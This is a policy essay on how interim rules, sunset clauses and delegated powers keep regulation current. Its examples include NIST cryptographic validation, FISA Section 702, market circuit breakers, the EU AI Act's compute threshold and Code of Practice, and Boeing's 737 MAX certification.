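The US standards agency, NIST, used an interim measure to deal with a backlog in its programme for validating cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use validated modules, and each certificate covers particular versions. Agencies can keep using an accepted version while a new one awaits validation, much as under the third default.

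The queue grew after NIST moved to a new edition of its requirements. The programme began accepting submissions under it in September 2020 and stopped accepting new ones under the old edition a year later. Reviews took years. Only 19 modules had completed the new process when NIST announced an interim option, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies with validation.

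The interim option covered modules that companies had submitted before 1 January 2024. According to a notice hosted by HCAI, a Californian health agency, it was voluntary, and a company could instead wait for a full review and a five-year certificate. An interim certificate lasted only two years. The testing laboratory atsec warns in *Final call to submit for interim validation* that it also gave less assurance, because the reviewers checked these modules less rigorously.

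NIST planned to close the interim option to submissions on 1 December 2024 and return to five-year certificates in 2025. By then the queue was "much improved", according to atsec. But *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market research firm ABI Research, puts the wait before a review can begin at close to two years. On 8 September 2026, 201 modules were in the process, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), though that count doesn't show how long each one has waited. Interim certificates from late 2024 expire in late 2026, and their owners presumably need another review, so NIST may have postponed some of the work it appeared to save.

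### Do interim rules become permanent?

The main objection to interim rules is that companies adapt to them. They hire staff and design products to comply, and once they have paid for this, they may prefer the familiar rule to a better one, especially if the familiar rule hinders new competitors. Regulators may then leave the rule alone because they face pressure to keep it and have other work to do.

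The evidence supports only part of this objection. Many American interim rules never received a final version, and China's measures are in their fourth year, but there is no evidence in either case that adaptation was the cause. An agency may leave an interim rule in place because it works, and China's full law may be late because officials disagree about it. The NIST programme is a modest counterexample, since the agency set an end to its interim certificates even though some companies wanted to keep the quicker route.

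Keeping an interim rule in place does the most damage when the rule was a mistake. In the earlier example, making people wait for a model whose true risk is 0.1% a month costs $270 million over 18 months. If the rule stays in place for another five years, the total reaches $1.17 billion. A permissive default can also stay in place too long. Allowing a model whose true risk is 1% a month costs $540 million over 18 months and $2.34 billion over the full six and a half years.

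Legislators who avoid interim rules for fear of making them permanent may make the lack of rules permanent instead. People also adapt to having no rule, as ChatGPT's users did when they came to rely on it for personal advice. The AI Act's exemption for systems already on sale will also leave some systems outside the high-risk duties for years after those duties begin.

This is a good reason to act early where the possible harm is large or irreversible, but not to pause every update, because most updates change little and a mistaken restriction can last as long as a mistaken permission.

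NIST's scheme suggests how to keep an interim measure temporary. It covered only products submitted before a fixed date, and the interim certificate was worth less than the full one, so companies still had a reason to want a full review. An AI regulator could let a developer offer a new model to a limited number of users after a short set of tests, and allow wider release only after a full review. The developer would then want the review to finish. An expiry date can add pressure, but the regulator would still need enough staff to complete the review.

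## Do sunset clauses make rules get reconsidered?

Legislators who worry that an interim rule or power will outlive its purpose can add a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. Without the clause, people who want to change a rule have to win a vote. The clause shifts that burden to the rule's supporters, who would otherwise only have to block changes.

Legislators may still renew the rule without thinking about it. The expiry date guarantees only that somebody has to act.

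### Sunsets, reviews, pilots and triggers

A review clause requires someone to examine a rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force even if the review is late or nobody acts on it. This happened when the EPA fell behind on its air pollution reviews.

A pilot rule is a temporary rule that regulators adopt to learn from. It often covers only part of a market, and the most informative pilots keep a comparison group. In May 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, lifted a restriction on selling borrowed shares for about 1,000 stocks and kept it for the others. The SEC found little reason in the comparison to keep the restriction and abolished it in 2007. It brought back a narrower version in 2010, after the financial crisis, because the pilot had run in calm markets and provided little evidence about panics.

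An event can also end a rule. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) distinguishes a standard sunset, set for a fixed date, from a conditional one, which depends on an evaluation of the law. An AI rule could similarly expire when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as finishing a week's programming without help. Unlike a fixed date, this would end the rule when the fact it relies on changes. But somebody has to measure the capability, and a developer that likes the existing rule has little reason to report the result quickly. It would also be odd to remove a protection just as models become more capable. Crossing the threshold should therefore start a review or bring in a stricter default instead of ending the rule.

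### The case for temporary laws

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to keep reconsidering whether it needed an army. In *Temporary Legislation*, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen retells this history and points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if legislators do nothing, since they can extend one and repeal the other (Gersen, 2007). The difference matters because passing any law takes so much effort.

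Gersen's main argument is that temporary laws help legislators get and use better information. If legislators are unsure what to do, a second vote lets them correct their mistakes with better evidence. A temporary law also lets them respond to a frightening event, when people tend to overestimate a new risk, without committing to the response for decades. And because lobbyists have to come back for the renewal, legislators can punish those who misled them the first time.

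These benefits depend on how uncertain the original decision was. If it was probably right, a second vote takes time and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. A duty to tell people they are talking to a machine rests on a durable premise and hardly needs an expiry date, but a list of approved safety tests rests on a fragile one and might.

Gersen concedes that legislators often ignore the evidence they have waited for. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers. But it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, so renewal is not always automatic. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing in *Lasting legislation* that sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process.

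Supporters also hope that an expiry date will help a controversial law pass, because opponents know they will get another chance. Underhill and Ayres tested this by asking 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law with no sunset, a standard sunset or a conditional sunset. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were not legislators, who bargain over many laws at once, so the result is only suggestive for Congress.

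The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás (2015) recommends that regulators who cannot predict how an innovation will develop use either temporary rules that they test and review systematically or "sunrise clauses", which set out a rule now but delay its start. The AI Act's postponed duties work like a sunrise clause, though legislators did not plan them as an experiment. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes another option, the regulatory sandbox, as a temporary waiver or change of the rules for a limited number of companies.

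One objection to sunset clauses is that people cannot plan around rules that keep expiring. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may give more certainty in the long run, because laws that never adapt stop matching the society they govern. This is persuasive if regulators test the rules, but if nobody studies a temporary rule, people face the uncertainty and regulators learn nothing from it.

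### What happened to American surveillance powers?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress gave investigators new powers in the Patriot Act and set some of the most controversial ones to expire at the end of 2005. Section 215 let investigators obtain business records and other "tangible things", and another provision let them keep wiretapping a suspect who switched phones. In 2004 Congress added a power to monitor foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a group.

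*Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight later expiry dates. The extensions lasted anywhere from weeks to years. When Congress renewed the powers for nearly four years in 2006, it required investigators to give facts showing why the records they wanted were relevant. That was a real change, but it did not stop the National Security Agency (NSA) from collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under Section 215. The public learned of this in 2013, when former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

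Two years later, the argument over bulk collection blocked a simple renewal. The powers expired on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress restored them with new limits. The leak supplied the evidence, and the expiry date forced Congress to vote on the powers. The public had little chance to object to the earlier renewals because people did not know how the government was using the powers. An AI sunset clause would have the same weakness if developers kept their incident records secret.

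The powers expired again in March 2020, although neither chamber of Congress had decided to end them. According to EFF (2020), a digital rights group, the House passed its own bill, the Senate then passed a 77-day extension without reforms, and the House left town without voting on the extension. A year later Congress still had not renewed the powers, but investigators could keep using them in investigations that had started before they expired.

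Section 702, a separate power from 2008, allows agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad through American companies without a court order for each target. This also collects messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search them. When Congress renewed the power in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports FBI figures showing that searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. Searches were already falling before the 2024 law. The expiry date may be part of the reason, because the FBI knew it would have to defend its record at renewal.

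At the next renewal, in April 2026, Congress extended Section 702 for about ten days. The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with some reforms, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). A day later both chambers agreed to a six-week extension instead. On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension, and the power lapsed the next day. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) traces much of the difficulty in renewing it to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Many Democrats would not extend the power once they knew who might run it. Their concern was reasonable, but it did not address whether the programme worked.

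Collection continued because the law lets existing orders run until they expire, and a court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, as *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains. The effective deadline was therefore 17 March 2027, nine months after the official one. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the power before the new Congress took office, while privacy advocates demanded a warrant requirement. Supporters were also considering adding the renewal to the annual defence bill, which legislators are reluctant to vote down. More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate.

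A transition period like this protects people who depend on a law if it ends suddenly, but removes much of the pressure to decide on time. The same trade-off would apply to an AI law. If the power to license models expired but existing licences lasted another year, developers could carry on and legislators could put off the renewal.

### State agencies and Utah's AI law

Texas tries to have state agencies studied before its legislature votes on whether to keep them. Since 1977, a Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public has reviewed agencies, usually every 12 years. An agency first evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff investigate, hold hearings and recommend changes. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright and merged about 50 more, while most of the others have continued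 with changes.

About half the states adopted sunset laws after 1976, but Gersen found that enthusiasm faded quickly because reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports better results where legislators might really let an agency expire and where renewal is an active choice. He found the most consistent gains from sunsets on whole agencies, though the gains varied widely between states. Sunsets on individual rules helped only when combined with serious legislative oversight.

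Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* adds that the threat of expiry gives legislators bargaining power over the executive. They can also use it against each other. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state medical board, after the lieutenant governor had used the renewal as leverage for unrelated measures, including a bill on public toilets. The governor had to call a special session to keep the board from expiring. An AI safety agency with a sunset clause would give legislators the same leverage.

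Utah put a one-year sunset on its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which took effect in May 2024. The Act required licensed professionals, such as accountants and nurses, to tell clients when they were dealing with generative AI. In March 2025, two months before the Act would have expired, *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (Utah Legislature, 2025) moved its repeal date to 1 July 2027 and made no other changes.

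A companion bill did change the rules, limiting professionals' disclosure duty to high-risk interactions, such as personalised medical or legal advice, and protecting companies whose AI identified itself as AI throughout an interaction. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025) describes the changes as narrowing the Act's reach. In the same session, legislators passed separate rules for mental health chatbots.

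Utah's sunset coincided with a real reconsideration of the Act within a year of it taking effect, though legislators could have extended the law unchanged. The state had also created an AI policy office to consult companies and run a "learning laboratory", which gave legislators a source of new information. A year was probably too short to learn whether disclosure helped clients, but companies had time to say which duties they found burdensome, and the changes mostly favoured them.

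### Stock-market circuit breakers

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within minutes. Automated programs were trading faster than people could follow. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by over 60% from those of moments earlier, some at a penny a share. The stock market's circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large fall, dated from the crash of 1987 and required a 10% fall in the whole index, so this "flash crash" didn't trigger them.

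| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2010 | The SEC approves pauses for individual stocks in the S&P 500 index, as a pilot lasting six months |
| September 2010 | The pilot expands to about 1,000 large companies and some funds |
| June 2011 | The SEC approves pauses for almost all other listed stocks |
| 31 May 2012 | The SEC approves a redesigned mechanism, "limit up–limit down", and new market-wide thresholds, both as pilots |
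| April 2013 | The new rules start to take effect |
| April 2019 | Limit up–limit down becomes permanent |
| March 2022 | The market-wide thresholds become permanent |

The SEC approved the first pilot five weeks after the crash. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes so people could check what was happening. Regulators could act this quickly because the rule was simple and the exchanges wanted it. The crash had forced the exchanges to cancel thousands of absurd trades, which angered their customers.

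The pilot soon showed a flaw in the breaker, which could act only after a bad trade had gone through. On 16 June a few mistaken trades in shares of the Washington Post Company set off the first pause, although the company's value had not really changed. The exchanges extended the pilot several times while they designed a better replacement, and they set some of the later extensions to end early if the replacement started.

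Limit up–limit down prevents bad trades. Software calculates a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades outside a band around it. For most large companies the band is 5% either way for most of the day, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

A harder test came on 24 August 2015, when a turbulent market opening triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Some funds paused repeatedly because trading resumed at prices that were still wrong. The exchanges changed how they calculated prices at the opening and restarted trading after a pause. They could not easily have found these problems in a quiet year, and making the first version permanent early might have left the problems in place for longer.

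The new market-wide rules pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and again at 13%, and close the market for the day at 20%. Nothing triggered them until March 2020, when 7% falls halted trading on four days as COVID-19 spread. A working group studied those days, concluded that the circuit breakers had worked as intended and recommended no major changes. The SEC then made the rules permanent, almost nine years after they began.

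Many of the extensions changed only the expiration date. Even so, of these examples, this one best supports temporary rules, because the exchanges collected data throughout, regulators could change the design without a new statute, and rare crises eventually provided evidence. The SEC kept extending the market-wide pilot for seven years before it had any halts to study. Renewing a rule without new evidence is not necessarily careless if regulators are still waiting for an event that will test it.

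The breakers also kept working while trading firms changed their programs, because they limit prices regardless of how any program works. A comparable AI rule might cut an agent's access to outside websites after a certain number of failed logins. But unlike a price, which is visible every second, the harm from a flattering chatbot may take months to appear and may never show up in anyone's data.

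### How expiry dates affect investment and lobbying

Gersen uses a simple sum to compare temporary and permanent laws. Suppose a law gives a company a benefit v each year, and the company values each later year at a fraction δ of the year before. A law that certainly lasts forever is then worth:

v + δv + δ²v + … = v / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10v. A law certain to end after two years is worth v + 0.9v, or 1.9v, so the company should spend much less lobbying for the two-year law. But if the law can be renewed, the company will have to lobby again every two years, and legislators can get its attention and donations each time. Gersen thinks a series of short laws may benefit legislators more than one permanent law.

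Companies also invest less in complying with a rule they expect to expire. Suppose a developer can meet a testing rule by building an automated system for $10 million or by hiring contractors for $4 million a year. (These figures are invented and ignore discounting.) Over five years, the system costs $10 million and the contractors cost $20 million. But if the developer expects the rule to expire after two years, it will hire contractors, who cost $8 million over that time. When legislators consider renewal, they will see a cost of $4 million a year, twice what it would have been if the developer had expected the rule to last five years.

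The developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks renewal is. It could hire contractors for two years and build the system only if the rule is renewed for another three. That plan costs $8 million + p × $10 million on average, where p is the probability of renewal. Building at once costs $10 million, so it is cheaper whenever p is above 20%. A sunset clause therefore distorts investment mainly when companies expect the rule to lapse.

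Gersen warns that temporary benefits cause the opposite distortion, because companies rush to use them before they end. Small AI developers with a two-year exemption, for instance, might hurry out a burst of releases just before it expired. Legislators would then see more activity than a permanent exemption would have caused.

It also matters who benefits if the law lapses. A government that wants to keep expiring surveillance powers has to make the case for renewal, and people regain some privacy if it fails. The expiry of a safety rule instead frees companies from it, and the people it protected have to organise again. Developers employ permanent lobbyists, while people who might be harmed by a future model don't know they are at risk. The case for sunsets is therefore stronger for exemptions, licences and emergency powers than for basic protections.

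### Is two years too long?

A rule with a two-year sunset clause would have stayed in force through about ten of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o. The table shows the chance that a rule's premise still holds when the rule expires, assuming, as before, one relevant release every seven weeks.

| Time to expiry | Releases spanned | Premise survives at 5% risk per release | Premise survives at 0.2% risk per release |
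|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 81% | 99% |
| 1 year | 7 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 years | 15 | 46% | 97% |
| 5 years | 37 | 15% | 93% |

A two-year sunset is too long for a rule that rests on a fragile premise, because the rule is more likely than not to be out of date before anyone has to reconsider it. Even five years is fairly safe when the premise is durable, and a shorter sunset would mostly create work.

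The shorter the sunset, the less time there is to gather evidence before work on renewal must begin. The median major American rule in the Cato Institute's sample took 401 days. At that pace, an agency would have to start replacing a two-year rule after 329 days, with less than 11 months of evidence. It would have to start replacing a one-year rule 36 days before the rule took effect. Legislatures can move faster, but Congress managed only short extensions of Section 702 in the spring of 2026, and AI rules would compete for time with the rest of its work.

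Frequent expiry dates are therefore a poor way to keep up with model releases. A five-year rule could require testers to report after each major release on whether the rule's factual premises still hold. If a premise fails, regulators would have to replace the affected part of the rule within, say, 90 days, or a cautious default would apply. Most releases change little, so most reports would need no response.

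### Review duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies mainly on reviews, some held every year and others every four years. It puts a five-year limit on some of the Commission's powers to amend it, but the duties on companies do not expire.

At the assumed pace, about seven releases would occur between yearly reviews of high-risk uses and banned practices, which is reasonable for lists of uses. About 30 would occur in a four-year gap, and a fragile premise would have only a 21% chance of lasting that long.

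The 2026 amendment also made the reviews less informative. The 2024 text set the first four-yearly evaluation for 2 August 2028, two years after most high-risk duties were meant to begin. With the new start dates, an evaluation on that day would draw on eight months of experience with stand-alone systems and none with AI built into products, because the duties for those products begin the same day.

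Legislators did reconsider part of the Act in 2026, but mainly because the high-risk duties were about to start. The review duties create no such pressure, because if the Commission finds a list out of date and legislators do nothing, the old list still applies.

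## How much can be delegated to a body that acts quickly?

In 2024, legislators gave the European Commission power to update some parts of the AI Act without a new law. This kind of delegation lets a legislature take its time deciding a rule's aims and limits while another body adjusts the details as models change.

Delegation can pass through several bodies. A legislature might require chatbots to respond safely to users in distress and let an agency define the test. The agency might then rely on a private laboratory to run the test, and the laboratory might rely on records from the developer. Each step can add speed and expertise, but it also moves the decision further from officials whom voters can remove.

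### How the Commission can change the AI Act

The EU treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law to the Commission, and they must define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use "delegated acts" to update the requirements for the documents companies must keep and to change the threshold at which a general-purpose model attracts extra safety duties. It can also add high-risk uses, but only in areas that legislators have already listed and only if the new use is at least as risky as those on the list. It cannot ban a practice this way, so the ban on sexual images made without consent needed a new law.

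The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state | No fixed limit |
| The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council | At once |
| Parliament or the Council can object | Three months, or less if both say they will not |
| Either institution can extend the period | Three more months |
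| The act takes effect if neither has objected | At the end of the period |

Parliament and the Council can each block an act alone, but neither can amend it. Objecting takes a majority of all members in Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so an act that few politicians care about goes through.

If there is one relevant release every seven weeks, the objection period spans about two releases, or four if it is extended. Legislators passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an urgent law, in a little over seven months, so the extended period is not much shorter. It is still much shorter than the time an ordinary law can take, since the original AI Act took about three years.

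Most of the powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on them nine months before they expire, but they renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before expiry. The time limit therefore resembles a review clause more than a sunset clause. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

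### Why hasn't the compute threshold changed?

The extra safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

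operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion parameters on the same number of tokens takes about 1.08 × 10^25, just above it.

This number can become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with models that no longer lead the field. As training methods improve, developers can stay below the threshold by building an equally capable model with fewer operations. Raising the threshold solves the first problem but makes the second worse. Legislators expected such changes, so they told the Commission to amend the threshold and add other measures of capability "when necessary".

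The experts who drafted the safety rules for these models assumed that the rules would cover five to 15 companies. Their July 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cites estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts the number of models above the threshold that month at about 33. One company can have several models, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks, but it was growing.

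France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. In February 2026, an internal note listed the threshold review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change. The text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold.

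The procedure did not cause this delay. If the Commission had adopted a new threshold in October 2025, even the longest objection period would have let it take effect by April 2026, four months before the Commission could begin fining companies. The Commission could have acted quickly but chose to be cautious, which may have been reasonable, since a better measure is hard to find and some of the pressure came from governments protecting local companies.

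A fixed deadline makes inaction easier to challenge. Another EU law required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 defining which chemicals disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The criteria followed only in 2017, but Sweden could point to a missed date, which a duty to act "when necessary" would not have given it. The Digital Omnibus does set a deadline for a different task. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that limit some high-risk duties where product law already protects people equally well.

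The Commission can deal with individual models without changing the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold, and can argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The company can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. Designating models individually is a sensible way to catch a small but dangerous one, but it would take a lot of staff time if dozens of companies contested their status.

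A body with delegated power also decides which tasks can wait. The same internal note gave lower priority to the criteria for designating individual models and to energy reporting. In October, the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) urged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy.

### What can American agencies decide after Loper Bright?

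In the United States, courts play a larger part in deciding how much power Congress has delegated. From 1984, under the "Chevron doctrine", judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give weight to an agency's reasoning.

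Congress can still delegate explicitly. Suppose a statute requires chatbot developers to have "adequate safeguards" and says nothing more. If an agency interprets this to include a test for sycophancy, a court will decide for itself whether the phrase requires one. If the statute instead tells the agency to define adequate safeguards in light of the risks to users, the court checks that the agency stayed within those limits and gave good reasons. Under the second wording, the agency could revise the test every year.

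The ruling makes it harder for agencies to update old statutes by reinterpreting them. Previously, an agency could often replace one reasonable reading with another when circumstances changed. Now, once the courts have settled the best reading, the agency has to follow it until Congress changes the law. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan feared that judges would take over questions that agencies understand better, and gave AI rules as an example. Supporters of the ruling reply that agencies had used vague statutes to claim powers Congress never gave them. For AI, Congress could address both concerns by saying explicitly which details an agency can change, and any law creating a federal AI regulator would need to do so.

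American legislators also have a weaker veto than European ones. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber of Congress could not cancel an executive decision. To overturn an agency's rule, Congress must pass a measure through both chambers and then either get the president's signature or override a veto. The European Parliament, acting alone, can stop a delegated act before it takes effect. A developer in Europe therefore learns within six months whether politicians will block a change, though EU courts can still annul it later. A developer in the United States may wait years for a court to decide whether a rule is valid.

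### How independent experts wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, too soon for the standards bodies to have written detailed rules. The Commission's AI Office instead had independent experts draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which explains how companies can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. The Code is still used in place of standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for these models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

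The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 participants, though the European Commission now gives the number as over 1,400. They included developers, academics, campaigners, copyright holders and governments. Three drafts of the code appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. Participants could comment in meetings or, according to the European Commission, in writing within two weeks. They sent more than 1,600 written submissions and attended 40 workshops.

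The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, two months later than planned but only 49 weeks after the call. A European standard takes 6.1 years on average. The text was finished faster largely because the 13 experts controlled it and could choose between conflicting comments, so a company could not delay a sentence by objecting to it. The standards committee needed consensus among participants from more than 20 countries.

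The Code lost some safeguards during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped numerical indicators of performance and told participants not to expect them in the final version. Earlier drafts also included whistleblower protections, but the final Code only refers to an existing EU law. Soder and Prović think this law would probably not protect employees in the United States, where several of the largest developers are based.

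Soder and Prović argue that the process could be more accessible and legitimate than traditional standard-setting, where participation fees can exclude small organisations. They also warn of tokenism, in which organisers invite people to comment without letting them influence the result. Two weeks is a short time for a charity with one AI specialist. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The participants were volunteers and were not representative of the public. The Code therefore has a better claim to expertise and speed than to input legitimacy.

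Companies that decline to sign the Code have the same legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they are expected to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. Companies that follow the Code, however, do not gain the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give them.

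### Who keeps the Code up to date?

When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led work on its safety chapter asked for regular reviews, for instance every two years, using a shorter process than the original drafting. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately, "but only in very rare and exceptional cases". Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments. They said the Office needed a unit that followed the latest research to notice such developments, because its existing staff were too busy with urgent deadlines.

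The Commission accepted the first request. It has promised to review the Code at least every two years, which means by July 2027 if counted from publication, and has said it may propose a streamlined process. Its published commitments do not include emergency updates. In February 2026, LexisNexis reported that the Commission had given lower priority to codes of practice, among other items, though this may not have ruled out work on them that year.

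In the meantime, the AI Office has relied on meetings and guidance. A taskforce of companies that signed the Code met for the fourth time in July 2026 to discuss how to apply the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interpreted in detail the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. Such guidance is quicker to produce than a new edition of the Code, but far fewer people help to write it, so it should not settle questions the drafters left open because participants disagreed.

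A new edition of the voluntary code would not bind the companies that signed the old one. The AI Office would invite them to sign again, and they can withdraw at any time. Companies therefore have some influence over how strict a revision can be, and an emergency update could not force a reluctant company to comply.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, has an emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when the practice threatens the stability of financial markets. ESMA must consult other authorities and publish its decision, which lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it. The EU's highest court upheld the power in 2014, partly because legislators had limited it closely. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, ESMA lowered the threshold at which traders had to report these bets from 0.2% of a company's shares to 0.1%.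 It renewed the measure three times and let it end after a year. An AI regulator could have a similar power, for example to require an extra test for three months at a time after a serious incident.

### Soft law and who enforces it

The Code is an example of soft law, which covers guidelines, codes of conduct and other rules that nobody can directly enforce in court. Marchant, the legal scholar of the pacing problem, thinks soft law is the best available answer to it. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he describes a database of 634 soft-law programmes on AI, which he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez compiled and tested against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds of the programmes had no public mechanism for ensuring that their promises were kept.

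The finding covers only how the programmes were designed, so some of the 420 may have worked anyway. But outsiders have little reason to trust a programme without such a mechanism. Marchant concluded that soft law works better when people see it as legitimate and it is enforced indirectly. Leading journals, for example, will publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Insurers can refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts can treat an established guideline as a measure of reasonable care.

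Marchant argues for soft law largely because legislation is slow. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to nanotechnology, 15 years after some people had insisted that only legislation could govern it. He concedes that AI is a hard case, because guidelines work best when companies benefit from following them, and some AI guidelines would cost companies money. For example, a company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer has little reason to make the chatbot less flattering.

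The Code has stronger backing than most soft law. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying duties. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents.

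Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission still faced criticism in October 2026 over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Enforcement still depends on what companies disclose. Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders, which argues that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to check them. The Code's safety experts had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the whole Act.

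### What happened when Boeing certified its own software?

Aviation shows the risk of relying on a company's own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it could not employ enough engineers to check everything. Flying became very safe under this system. The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an older design, with larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

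MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA delegated more of the work as certification went on. By late 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the US transport department's inspector general. That year Boeing also changed the MCAS software so that it could operate at low speeds and move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees in the original design. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training airline pilots would need.

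The employees who acted for the FAA also worked for Boeing, which wanted the aircraft finished. In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw some 1,500 Boeing staff in the programme.

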